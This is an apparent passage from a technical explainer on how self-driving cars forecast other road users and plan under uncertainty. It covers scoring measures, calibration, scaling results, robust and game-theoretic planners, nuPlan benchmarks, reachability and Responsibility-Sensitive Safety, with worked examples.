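The probabilities $p_k$ don't appear in this formula. Suppose pedestrians at a certain kerb step out 10% of the time, and a forecast contains two exactly correct trajectories, one for waiting and one for stepping out. One of the two always matches what the pedestrian does, so the error is zero even if the predictor gives stepping out a probability of 50%.

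Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE, an error score, also kept falling as they allowed their network to guess more trajectories, whether or not its probabilities were accurate.

One alternative is to weight each trajectory's error by its probability. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure alongside minADE. Another alternative is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to what happened. The table compares these measures for the same kerb, assuming the two trajectories are 4 metres apart on average.

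| Predicted chance of stepping out | Best-of-2 error | Probability-weighted error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 m | 0.40 m | Infinite |
| 10% (correct) | 0 m | 0.72 m | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 m | 2.00 m | 0.69 |

The weighted error penalises the 50% forecast, but it gives the best score to the predictor that always forecasts that nobody will step out. Only log loss gives the correct probability the best score.

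Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge ranks entries by a version of mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a predictor for giving its correct trajectories higher confidence than its wrong ones. The calculation uses only the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, although Ettinger and colleagues present it as doing so. Squaring every confidence, for example, would change 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.1 to 0.01 but leave the order and the score the same. A good mAP therefore shows that a predictor ranks possible futures well, but a planner can't treat its confidences as frequencies without further checks.

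### How accurate are the forecasts?

Ettinger and colleagues compared an early network with the assumption that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Over eight seconds, the network reduced the average error from 11.0 metres to 1.34 metres for vehicles, and from 1.58 metres to 0.64 metres for pedestrians. Part of this improvement comes from the scoring, since the network made six guesses and the assumption gave one prediction.

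MotionLM's results on Waymo's test data show how much harder it is to forecast interactions. The results are averages over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds, and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A miss means that none of the six forecasts was close enough to what happened. To avoid a miss in the joint test, a single forecast has to be close for both road users.

| MotionLM (2023) | Best-of-6 error | Missed |
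|---|---|---|
| One road user at a time | 0.55 m | 10.6% |
| Two interacting road users | 0.89 m | 41.2% |

MotionLM ranked first in the interactive test with an mAP of 0.218, ahead of an earlier Waymo model that scored 0.205 but had a slightly smaller best-of-6 error. Waymo has since changed its ranking measure, so the scores of later winners, such as Zhou and colleagues' model, aren't directly comparable. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo isn't holding formal challenges in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboards.

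The size of an error in metres is also only a rough guide to its danger. An error of 0.64 metres may be the difference between a pedestrian standing on the kerb and standing in the road, but it rarely matters if a car is two metres further along its motorway lane than predicted. Waymo partly accounts for this in its definition of a miss by halving the permitted error for road users whose initial speed is below 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace.

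### Does more data help?

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo studied how forecasts improve with more data and computing power. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 networks similar to MotionLM, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Each network received five seconds of movement and jointly forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users.

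The loss, which here is the log loss on each half-second movement or similar small step, fell steadily as training compute $C$ increased. A curve of the following form fitted it well:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows and the loss approaches a floor, $L_\infty$. Some of this floor may come from real unpredictability in what people do. Baniodeh and colleagues think the main causes of the floor are limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic description of the scene. A better description, perhaps including camera images, might lower it.

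With ten times as much compute, the best results came from making the network about 4.3 times as large and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that it was smaller partly because driving data is so repetitive that it takes a lot of examples to cover less common manoeuvres. Small networks run faster, which is useful in a car.

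Better forecasts don't necessarily make a car drive better. A planner's mistakes don't affect what happens next in a replayed recording, but they do in a closed-loop test, where one small error can lead to another. Several studies found that scores on recordings poorly predicted closed-loop driving performance.

Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained their networks further to follow a route, then used them to control a car in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, while the rest were controlled by learned models and could react. Every tenth of a second, the software sampled 128 trajectories for the car and chose one that was close to the rest, with an adjustment for progress along the route. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

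In closed-loop simulation, failures fell as training compute rose, following a similar curve to the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues think earlier studies found a weaker connection between loss and driving performance because they compared networks of different designs, while this study changed only the scale. The failure count combines collisions with driving too slowly, so it doesn't show how much safer the larger networks were. The tests also cover too small a range of compute to establish that the trend would continue.

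### Does 10% mean 10%?

When a well-calibrated predictor gives pedestrians a 10% chance of stepping out, about one in ten do. A planner seems to need such probabilities, although Zhou and colleagues write that it needs only the ranking of possible futures. In the earlier crossing game, the car should go only if the chance that the pedestrian goes is below about 2%. The pedestrian waiting would rank as the more likely future whether that chance was 1% or 40%, so the ranking alone isn't enough to decide whether the car should go.

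Wu and colleagues find that winner-take-all training often produces uninformative probabilities, and they trace the reason to its mathematics. The training pulls each trajectory towards the average of the recordings that are closest to it:

$$\hat{y}_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i \in C_k} y_i$$

where $C_k$ is the set of those recordings and $N_k$ is how many there are. This is the same rule as in k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters. It tends to cut a single manoeuvre into many slightly different trajectories and split the probability between them. A small shift in one trajectory can also move recordings to its neighbour and change both probabilities.

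Software distorts the forecast when it keeps only the most probable trajectories. Suppose a network gives a 90% probability to a single trajectory in which a person waits, and divides the other 10% equally among 20 trajectories in which the person crosses at different speeds and angles. The six most probable trajectories are then the one for waiting and five for crossing, which have a probability of 0.5% each. If the software keeps only those six and rescales their probabilities to total 100%, the chance of crossing falls to 2.5/92.5, or 2.7%, although the network's original 10% was correct.

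Wu and colleagues propose merging similar trajectories before discarding any, which would keep the full 10%. They also propose a correction that shares probability between neighbouring trajectories. They report better rankings and smaller distance errors on several existing networks without retraining them, but neither result proves that the probabilities match real frequencies.

The choice of training scenes can also distort probabilities. Suppose that 10% of pedestrians at a kerb step out, but a search for interesting interactions is nine times as likely to select a scene in which somebody steps out as one in which nobody does. Half the selected scenes will then contain a pedestrian stepping out, and a network that learns this dataset perfectly will predict a 50% chance that a pedestrian steps out. The network will appear well calibrated when tested on other scenes from the same dataset,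 so engineers would have to test it on unselected driving to discover the error.

### Rare and unfamiliar scenes

Good average results can hide poor forecasts of unusual behaviour and of the encounters in which a car most needs a forecast. In Ettinger and colleagues' standard test, their network missed 13% of pedestrians at eight seconds. In the interactive test, it missed 89% of the pairs that included a pedestrian. The interactive test is harder partly because the forecast has to match both road users, and the network had forecast each one separately before the researchers combined the results. Newer networks do better.

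*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) points out that predictors also have to allow for drivers who break traffic rules and for children, who move differently from adults. Predictors can also fail on unfamiliar streets. Hagedorn and colleagues report that many are vulnerable to distribution shift and often produce trajectories that leave the road.

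A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Baniodeh and colleagues, found that adding unusual situations to the training data significantly improved performance. Waymo has released *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of challenging, uncommon situations.

Even a network with correct probabilities may miss a rare event, because the software samples only a limited number of futures. For some of their accuracy tests, Baniodeh and colleagues drew 64 samples and reduced them to 12. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out, there is a 53% chance ($0.99^{64}$) that she does so in none of the 64 samples. Drawing more samples makes this less likely but takes more computing time.

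More samples don't help if the network's input describes the scene badly. The Waymo dataset's forecasting task covers three types of road user: vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The input might describe the skateboarding child from the earlier example, who is holding on to a bus, as a pedestrian moving at 25 miles per hour. The network would still produce six trajectories with a confidence for each, but the child might not let go of the bus in any of them.

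## How does a planner act on an uncertain prediction?

Even with a perfectly calibrated prediction, the planner has to choose a single trajectory. If the woman at the kerb has a 30% chance of stepping out, the car can't both drive past her and stop. Börve (2026), in *Towards Safe and Efficient, Interactive Planning with Learning-based Optimal Control*, distinguishes planners that consider only the most probable future, those that consider a distribution of futures, and those that consider a set of distributions in case the predicted one is wrong.

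### Weighing costs by their probability

A planner that uses the whole distribution usually looks for the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i p_i\, C(a, i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of future $i$, and $C(a, i)$ is the penalty for action $a$ if that future happens. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for a needless stop. If the woman steps out with probability $p$, the average penalty is $1{,}000p$ for driving on and $1 - p$ for stopping, so stopping is better when $p$ exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

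Probabilities this small are hard to estimate from data. Suppose engineers recorded 1,000 people waiting at similar kerbs, and none of them stepped out. If the true rate were 0.3%, three times the threshold, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing nobody step out, so the recordings can't confidently rule out that rate. Drawing 64 samples from a predictor, as in the earlier example, is no better, because the estimate is either zero or at least 1.6%, about 16 times the threshold.

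Giving human life more weight makes this harder. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the decision depends on whether the woman steps out more often than once in 10,000 times, and engineers need about ten times as many recordings to tell.

The exact probability matters less when the car has a moderate option. Suppose slowing gently has a cost of 0.2 and prevents 95% of the collisions that would happen if the car kept its speed. Its expected cost is $0.2 + 50p$, so it is the best choice for any $p$ between about 0.02% and 1.6%. An estimate can be several times too high or too low without changing what the car does.

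### Limiting the chance of a collision

Engineers can avoid putting a price on a collision by setting a limit on its probability instead. The planner then looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \varepsilon$$

A limit on collision risk still requires an accurate estimate of a small probability, and the limit has to be very low. A car that meets 100 pedestrians a day and accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting each one would hit somebody every ten days on average. A limit alone also doesn't make the planner reduce a risk that is already just below it.

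Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, combine the two approaches. Their planner adds the following cost for an estimated collision probability $\hat P$:

$$C_{\text{risk}} = \omega_{\text{soft}}\,\hat P + \omega_{\text{hard}}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat P > \delta]$$

The first term makes every increase in risk count. The second adds a large fixed penalty once the risk exceeds the threshold $\delta$.

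Another option is to limit something that happens often enough to measure. The planner in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) limits violations of a safety envelope, the space a car should keep clear around itself so that it can avoid a crash. People regularly violate this envelope in dense traffic. The planner may violate it for no more than a chosen percentage of the time, which engineers can compare with the percentage for human drivers.

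Bernhard intends this for dense traffic below 50 km/h, where crashes tend to be less severe. The limit is easier to check than a collision probability, but it is only a substitute for one, and a car could stay within it while making all its violations next to children.

### Allowing for errors in the probabilities

A planner can also prepare for its probabilities being wrong. If the estimate is 0.1% but the data can't rule out 0.3%, it can plan for 0.3%. In general, it chooses the action whose expected cost is lowest under the worst distribution that is still plausible:

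$$\min_a \max_{q \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_i q_i\, C(a, i)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of distributions close to the estimated one, and it shrinks as more data comes in. Engineers call this approach distributionally robust.

*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) tests its planner on a simulated crossing. A self-driving car and a human-driven one both start 15 metres away at 20 km/h. Each second, the simulated driver either brakes or drives on, with probabilities that depend on how soon each car will arrive. The planner looks six seconds ahead, so it must consider 64 possible sequences of the driver's decisions.

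| Planner | Samples of human decisions | Expected cost | Self-driving car crosses first | Safety margin broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for every sequence, however unlikely | None | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.00% | About 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
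| Knows the true probabilities | Not needed | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

With a thousand samples, the planner avoided most of the performance loss that comes from preparing for everything, but even with a billion it didn't do as well as it would have if it had known the true probabilities. In this set-up, shrinking the set of plausible distributions tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many samples. Börve and colleagues suggest that their mathematical bounds may be too conservative.

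The planner with perfect knowledge made the car more efficient but not safer. It broke the safety margin most often because it could take more risk while staying within the permitted 10%.

The test was also easy for the learning software because the simulated driver chose between two options using the same type of formula that the software was trying to learn. The mathematical guarantee depends on this match. None of the distributions in the set would include a driver stalling in the middle of the crossing.

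### Waiting to find out

A planner may do better by delaying its decision until it knows more. The standard framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which combines the states, actions, transition model, observations and beliefs described at the start. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The lowest expected cost from belief $b$ onwards is

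$$V(b) = \min_a \left[ C(b,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \right]$$

where $C(b,a)$ is the average immediate cost of action $a$, and $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after taking that action and observing $o$. The sum makes information valuable without any separate reward for it, because a better-informed planner can choose a cheaper action later.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman means to cross, and a needless stop carries a penalty of 1. Stopping at once then has an expected penalty of 0.7. The car could instead slow down for a second, at a penalty of 0.1, and see what she does. If everyone who means to cross gives a clear sign within that second, and nobody else does, the car stops only when necessary and the expected penalty is 0.1.

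An observation has to be very reliable to justify driving past somebody. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the people who mean to cross give no sign. The risk of hitting one of them raises the cost of delaying by 0.3, to 0.4, which is still less than the cost of stopping at once. But if 1 in 100 give no sign, the probability that a person without a sign means to cross is about 0.4%. This is above the 0.1% threshold, so the car should stop whatever it sees, and delaying gains nothing.

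Solving a POMDP exactly is usually far too slow for a car. With four actions and three possible observations per step, looking five steps ahead involves 248,832 sequences. Planners such as PORCA therefore examine a sample of these sequences.

Another way to save time is to train a policy in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each nearby human-driven car, a network predicts the probability of five actions: keeping speed, accelerating, braking, changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right. The software measures how evenly each prediction spreads its probability, gives closer cars more weight, and uses the result as a distance. In training, it judges situations by the worst set of probabilities within that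 distance of the prediction.

This makes the policy cautious when the predictor gives several actions similar probabilities, but not when it gives a high probability to the wrong action. If the predictor gives 99% to "keeps its lane", the policy is barely more cautious, even if the other car is about to swerve.

On simulated roads with two, three and four lanes, the program completed all its test drives without a collision. Two programs that assumed their predictions were correct completed between 91% and 100% of theirs. A simple rule-based program also completed every drive, but it accelerated and braked less smoothly. The simulated drivers followed variants of the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula described earlier, so they reacted to the car in front but not to gestures or hesitation.

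### Plans that branch

Contingency planning simplifies the POMDP by assuming that the uncertainty will clear up at a particular time. The plan has a single first step and then a separate branch for each possible future:

$$\min_{a_0} \left[ C(a_0) + \sum_i p_i \min_{a_i} C_i(a_0, a_i) \right]$$

The car must take the same first step $a_0$ in every future because it doesn't yet know which one it is in. Once it finds out, it can choose a different continuation $a_i$ for each future.

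Suppose the car is 12 metres before the crossing line, can brake at 6 m/s², and will learn in one second whether the woman is crossing. If it keeps its speed $v$ until then, it needs

$$v \times 1 + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} \le 12$$

to be able to stop at the line. The highest speed that satisfies this is about 7.4 m/s, or 17 miles per hour. The car must already have slowed to this speed when it is 12 metres away, or it will lose the option of waiting and then stopping.

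If the car arrives at 10 m/s instead, it could still stop by braking hard at once. It could also brake at about 3.4 m/s² for the first second, which slows it to 6.6 m/s and leaves just enough room to stop afterwards. If the woman stays put, the car speeds up again. If the planner had to commit to one fixed trajectory that was safe whether or not she stayed put, the car would have to stop every time.

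The result depends heavily on timing. If the software takes half a second to respond to what the woman does, the highest safe speed at 12 metres falls from 7.4 m/s to 6 m/s. If she hesitates for three seconds, the car would have to approach at about 3.6 m/s, a jogging pace, to keep both options open. If the planner assumes she will decide within one second and she takes longer, the car has to brake at the full 6 m/s², which makes it harder for the driver behind to stop in time.

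### The freezing robot problem

In these calculations, the car's plan has no effect on what the woman does. A planner that assumes this in heavy traffic may be unable to move. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. If a robot in a dense crowd predicts everyone's movements as if it weren't there, the predicted positions soon cover all the space ahead. Every path looks unsafe, so the robot stops, although people get through such crowds by making room for each other.

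The same thing can happen to a car trying to join a line of traffic. Suppose it needs a gap of 15 metres and the other cars are all driving 12 metres apart. If the planner predicts that they will stay 12 metres apart, it will wait until the whole line has passed. But if one driver slows by 1 m/s for three seconds to let the car in, the gap in front of her grows to 15 metres.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues argue in *INTERACT* (2026) that the forecast has to depend on the plan, so that it covers what the drivers would do if the car began to merge. Better accuracy alone doesn't help, because a forecast that the gaps will stay at 12 metres may already be perfectly accurate for as long as the car stays where it is.

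Excessive caution can also cause crashes. Bernhard cites several studies in which automated cars had a disproportionate number of minor accidents where a human driver hit them from behind. Bernhard also describes a car turning left across oncoming traffic when the car in front brakes. The turning car brakes sharply mid-turn to keep a safe following distance, and an oncoming driver who expected it to clear the road hits it.

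### Moving so as to influence people

Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions*, let the planner take people's reactions into account. It predicts that the other driver will choose whatever is best for her given the car's plan, and then picks the plan with the best combined outcome for the car:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a R_{\text{car}}\big(a, h^*(a)\big), \qquad h^*(a) = \arg\max_h R_{\text{human}}(a, h)$$

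Here $h^*(a)$ is the driver's predicted response to the car's action $a$. The researchers estimated the driver's reward, $R_{\text{human}}$, from examples of driving. The car could then pull in front of a driver to make her slow down, or back up slightly at a crossroads to get her to go first. These manoeuvres followed from the predicted responses, so nobody had to program them individually.

In a companion paper, *Information gathering actions over human internal state*, Sadigh and colleagues used a self-driving car's movements to learn what a human driver was like. The car edges towards the driver's lane and observes her reaction. An attentive driver tends to slow down, while a distracted one may carry on as before.

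The other driver may not respond as predicted, which makes relying on the prediction dangerous. Suppose a planner scores merging now 2 points better than waiting, but subtracts 1,000 points for the collision that happens if the other driver fails to brake. Merging is worthwhile only if the chance that she fails to brake is below 0.2%. A planner that treats her best response as certain ignores that chance. Edging over first is safer as long as the car can still move back, but the edging itself may make a nervous driver swerve.

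Mustafa and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their planner generates many slightly different sequences of steering and acceleration. For each group of similar sequences, a learned model predicts several ways the other drivers might respond. The planner calculates the expected penalty and the collision probability, then averages the sequences, giving most weight to those with the lowest penalties. It isn't rewarded for gathering information, but a movement that makes other drivers' intentions clearer can lower the estimated risk, so the planner sometimes edges the car forward, which tests whether another driver will yield.

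This planner was compared in simulation with four reduced versions of it. In the following test, the car had to join a road from a slip road while another vehicle approached.

| How the planner predicted the other driver | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Without considering the car's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Given the car's previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s |
| One most likely response to each new plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
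| Several responses, with probabilities fixed in advance | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Several responses, with probabilities that change as the encounter unfolds | 0% | 8.3 s |

The three reduced versions that allowed for the other driver's reactions merged faster than the one that ignored them, but crashed more often. Mustafa and colleagues explain that these planners overestimated how willing the other driver was to cooperate. The full planner avoided this by accounting for the chance that she would keep going.

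Zero collisions in only 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%. In a lane-changing test, the full planner completed 75% of its merges, compared with 37.5% for the version that ignored reactions. The paper reports 20 runs for this test too, but 37.5% of 20 is not a whole number, and the published percentages fit 16 runs. The simulated drivers reacted, and some were less cooperative than others, but they followed a formula. None of the three test situations involved influencing a pedestrian.

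### Treating the encounter as a game

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, describe BIBeR, a planner that guards against uncooperative drivers in another way. It begins with 128 possible trajectories for the car and five for each nearby vehicle. The software then goes through the vehicles in turn, changing the weight $w$ of each trajectory according to how well it fits with what the others are likely to do:

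$$w^{k+1} = w^k e^{cR}$$

The reward $R$ is higher for progress and comfort and lower for trajectories that lead to collisions. Ten rounds of this process approximate an equilibrium. The number $c$ is the software's confidence in its model of a particular driver. It rises when the adjusted prediction matches the driver's recent movements better than the original prediction did, and falls otherwise.

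Suppose the original prediction gives a driver a 30% chance of yielding and a 70% chance of keeping her speed. With the car committed to merging, the reward is −0.1 if she yields and −1 if she keeps her speed, because that leads to a crash. Ten rounds raise the probability that she yields from 30% to over 99.9% with $c = 1$, but only to 51% with $c = 0.1$.

The first result is reasonable if she has seen the car and wants to avoid a crash, but very dangerous if she is looking at her phone. Lowering $c$ when she fails to respond makes the car more cautious, provided the car notices her lack of response before it has moved too far across. In tests with learned simulated drivers, adjusting $c$ helped the car keep a safer time gap, especially during lane changes.

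### Simple rules and learned planners in nuPlan

nuPlan, the simulator used in one of Gigaflow's tests, provides a common test for many planners. It gives each planner a score out of 100 based on collisions, progress, comfort and similar measures. In its reactive mode, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) presented a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, that beat the learned planners of the time. It predicts that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction, tries several speeds along its lane, and picks the option it rates highest. On a standard set of 1,118 scenarios, it scored 92, while three learned planners, Urban Driver, GC-PGP and PlanCNN, scored between 64 and 72.

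The test suited PDM-Closed because most of the scenarios are routine and the planner recalculates ten times a second, so its forecasts have to be accurate only for a very short time. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR, assuming constant speed and direction predicted the other cars' motion over the next tenth of a second better than their learned predictor did, even when a neural network controlled those cars.

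A newer benchmark, interPlan, uses the same simulator but has hand-made scenarios with jaywalkers, badly parked cars and lane changes in dense traffic. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and its score dropped to 42.

Several newer planners have outperformed it. The best version of BIBeR first discards trajectories that would collide if everyone kept their speed and direction. *INTERACT* starts with five distinct manoeuvres, predicts how other drivers would respond to each, and then improves each manoeuvre by trying small changes. TerraZero learned by self-play and makes no explicit predictions. The table also includes DiffusionPlanner, a later learned planner.

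| Planner | Standard set | Hard set | interPlan (80 scenarios) | interPlan lane changes (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.9 | 61.6 |
| DiffusionPlanner | 82.8 | 69.2 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| BIBeR, best version | 92.8 | 83.0 | 60.1 | 84.5 |
| INTERACT | 93.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 89.1 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | Not reported | 70.9 | Not reported |

The best planners now score almost the same on the standard set. The hard set is unfair to PDM-Closed because it consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed had scored worst. The last two planners switch order on the larger version of interPlan, which has 335 scenarios, with INTERACT scoring 79.1 and TerraZero 71.3.

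TerraZero's results show that a learned planner can now beat PDM-Closed even on the routine scenarios. But much of BIBeR's improvement came from SPDM, the simpler planner that supplies its trajectories. SPDM extends PDM-Closed to allow lane changes but still assumes that nobody reacts. SPDM alone scored 84.1 on the lane-change scenarios, and BIBeR's game calculation added less than half a point.

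Predicting reactions mattered more when the simulated drivers behaved more like people. When a neural network controlled the other cars, SPDM's score on the lane changes fell to 63.4, while BIBeR scored 70.0. But on the standard set, BIBeR scored slightly lower than SPDM. Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge that even these learned drivers reproduce only some human behavior.

INTERACT's results are similar. Replacing its predicted reactions with an assumption of constant speed and direction lowered its score by 1.2 points on the hard set and 3.8 on the lane changes. This is modest evidence, because there were only 30 lane-change scenarios and one complete failure can lower the average by 3.3 points.

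INTERACT also shows how a planner can exploit an outdated prediction. It predicts the other drivers' responses once for each of the five manoeuvres, and doesn't update those predictions as it adjusts the manoeuvre. A penalty keeps each adjusted plan close to the original. Without this penalty, the car made more progress on the hard set, but its score for keeping a safe time gap fell by 6.3 points. The planner had found trajectories that looked safe only because the predicted drivers were still responding to the original manoeuvre.

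Predicting reactions also takes time. According to Distelzweig and colleagues' timings, INTERACT needs about 33 milliseconds to generate a manoeuvre, 172 to predict the responses over five seconds and 32 to improve the plan. That comes to about 237 milliseconds even if the computer handles all five manoeuvres in parallel. The nuPlan simulator takes a new plan every 100 milliseconds, but it can pause the traffic until the planner has finished.

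## What can be guaranteed when people act outside the model?

Most of the planners described so far have been tested only against simulated drivers who follow a formula. A mathematical guarantee can cover much more than tests can, because it applies to every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. But every guarantee depends on some assumption about people, and it no longer holds when a person breaks that assumption.

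### Avoiding everywhere a person could reach

Reachability analysis assumes very little about people. It ignores what a person is likely to do and calculates every place she could physically get to. If she starts at $y_0$ and can't move faster than $v_{\max}$, then after $t$ seconds she must be somewhere in the set

$$R(t) = \{\, y : \lVert y - y_0 \rVert \le v_{\max}\, t \,\}$$

If the planner assumes a top speed for a pedestrian, the places she could reach form a circle around her starting point that grows with time. The planner accepts a trajectory only if the car stays outside the circle at every moment. As long as she doesn't exceed the assumed speed, the car can't hit her, whatever she intends and whether or not she is paying attention.

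The guarantee requires extreme caution. Suppose the woman at the kerb is standing 1 metre from the car's path and can move at 3 m/s. She could be in the path after a third of a second. A car 4.5 metres long travelling at 10 m/s takes 0.45 seconds to pass her, so even when its front bumper is level with her, she has time to run into its side. A more practical guarantee only requires the car to be standing still before she could touch it. If the car responds in a tenth of a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it can pass her at no more than about 1.6 m/s, or less than 4 miles per hour. It would have to pass everybody on the pavement at this speed, and every parked van that might be hiding somebody.

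Driving very slowly on a motorway doesn't guarantee that a car won't be hit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by other cars. That car can do nothing to ensure that the others won't hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. This resembles the freezing robot problem, except that the space ahead is blocked by everything people could do instead of what they will probably do.

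Reachability still needs a limit on how people can move. The limit of 3 m/s is too low for a good runner or someone on an electric scooter. Raising it to 10 m/s would cover almost everyone on foot, but the car would then have to stop for people standing much further away.

Engineers can make the circle smaller by assuming that pedestrians stay on the pavement or that drivers keep to their lanes. The car can then drive at a useful speed, but its guarantee no longer covers everything people can physically do.

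### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, chose their assumptions by turning to the law. Drivers have a duty to take reasonable care, which includes allowing for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they could possibly do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns this duty into formulas based on five rules:

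- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something other people give you, not something you can take.
- Be careful where you can't see well.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule gives the following distance. The car behind needs enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes hard without warning:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

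If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_r$ is the braking the rear car is sure to manage afterwards.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 miles per hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres before it starts to brake and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car takes 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 43.2 metres.

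The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is fairly short. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the car has $\rho$ seconds to respond, then must brake at $b_r$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula provides exactly enough room for this, so every dangerous period ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. The car can also deal with each vehicle around it separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the part about following another car with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and describes a way to turn the verified model into code that the proof still covers.

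A verified proof still depends on assumed numbers. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises from 43.2 to 48.2 metres. A car that kept the shorter distance and did no more than the rules require would hit the car in front at about 6.3 m/s, or 14 miles per hour. In practice it would probably brake harder, and braking at 4.4 m/s² would avoid the crash.

A car in front can also stop much faster than any brakes allow, for example if its driver is looking at her phone and hits a stationary lorry. To allow for this, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as already stationary, which requires a gap of 68.2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the numbers.

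Even 43 metres is longer than the gap many drivers leave. Drivers in the Intelligent Driver Model, described earlier, would aim for about 34 metres at this speed. Other drivers may therefore keep moving into the gap in front of the self-driving car, forcing it to drop back each time.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car using RSS will never cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one. If everyone followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no collisions, but the car can control only its own driving.

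This distinction matters most for pedestrians. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, it must brake for her. If she steps out when the car is closer than that and it hits her, the car is "not responsible". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at normal speed rather than slow down in case she steps out.

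Suppose the car is travelling at 25 miles per hour when she steps out 10 metres ahead. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it hits her at about 18 miles per hour. If it had slowed to 15 miles per hour because she was leaning forward, it would have stopped more than 3 metres short of her. Under the paper's rules, the faster car is not to blame. The fifth rule requires the car to avoid an accident that is already developing, but it doesn't require the car to slow down because a pedestrian looks likely to break the law.

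RSS therefore works better as a minimum standard than as a complete way of driving. A planner can obey the RSS limits and still use a prediction to slow down earlier than they require.

On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so the car must be more careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a standing pedestrian might accelerate towards the road at 2 m/s² for half a second before reacting, and then slow to a stop at the same rate. She moves 25 centimetres while speeding up and 25 while slowing down, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around her. A child chasing a ball might not stop at all, and at the same acceleration would cover a metre in the first second, ending up well outside the circle.

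### Noticing that the model is wrong

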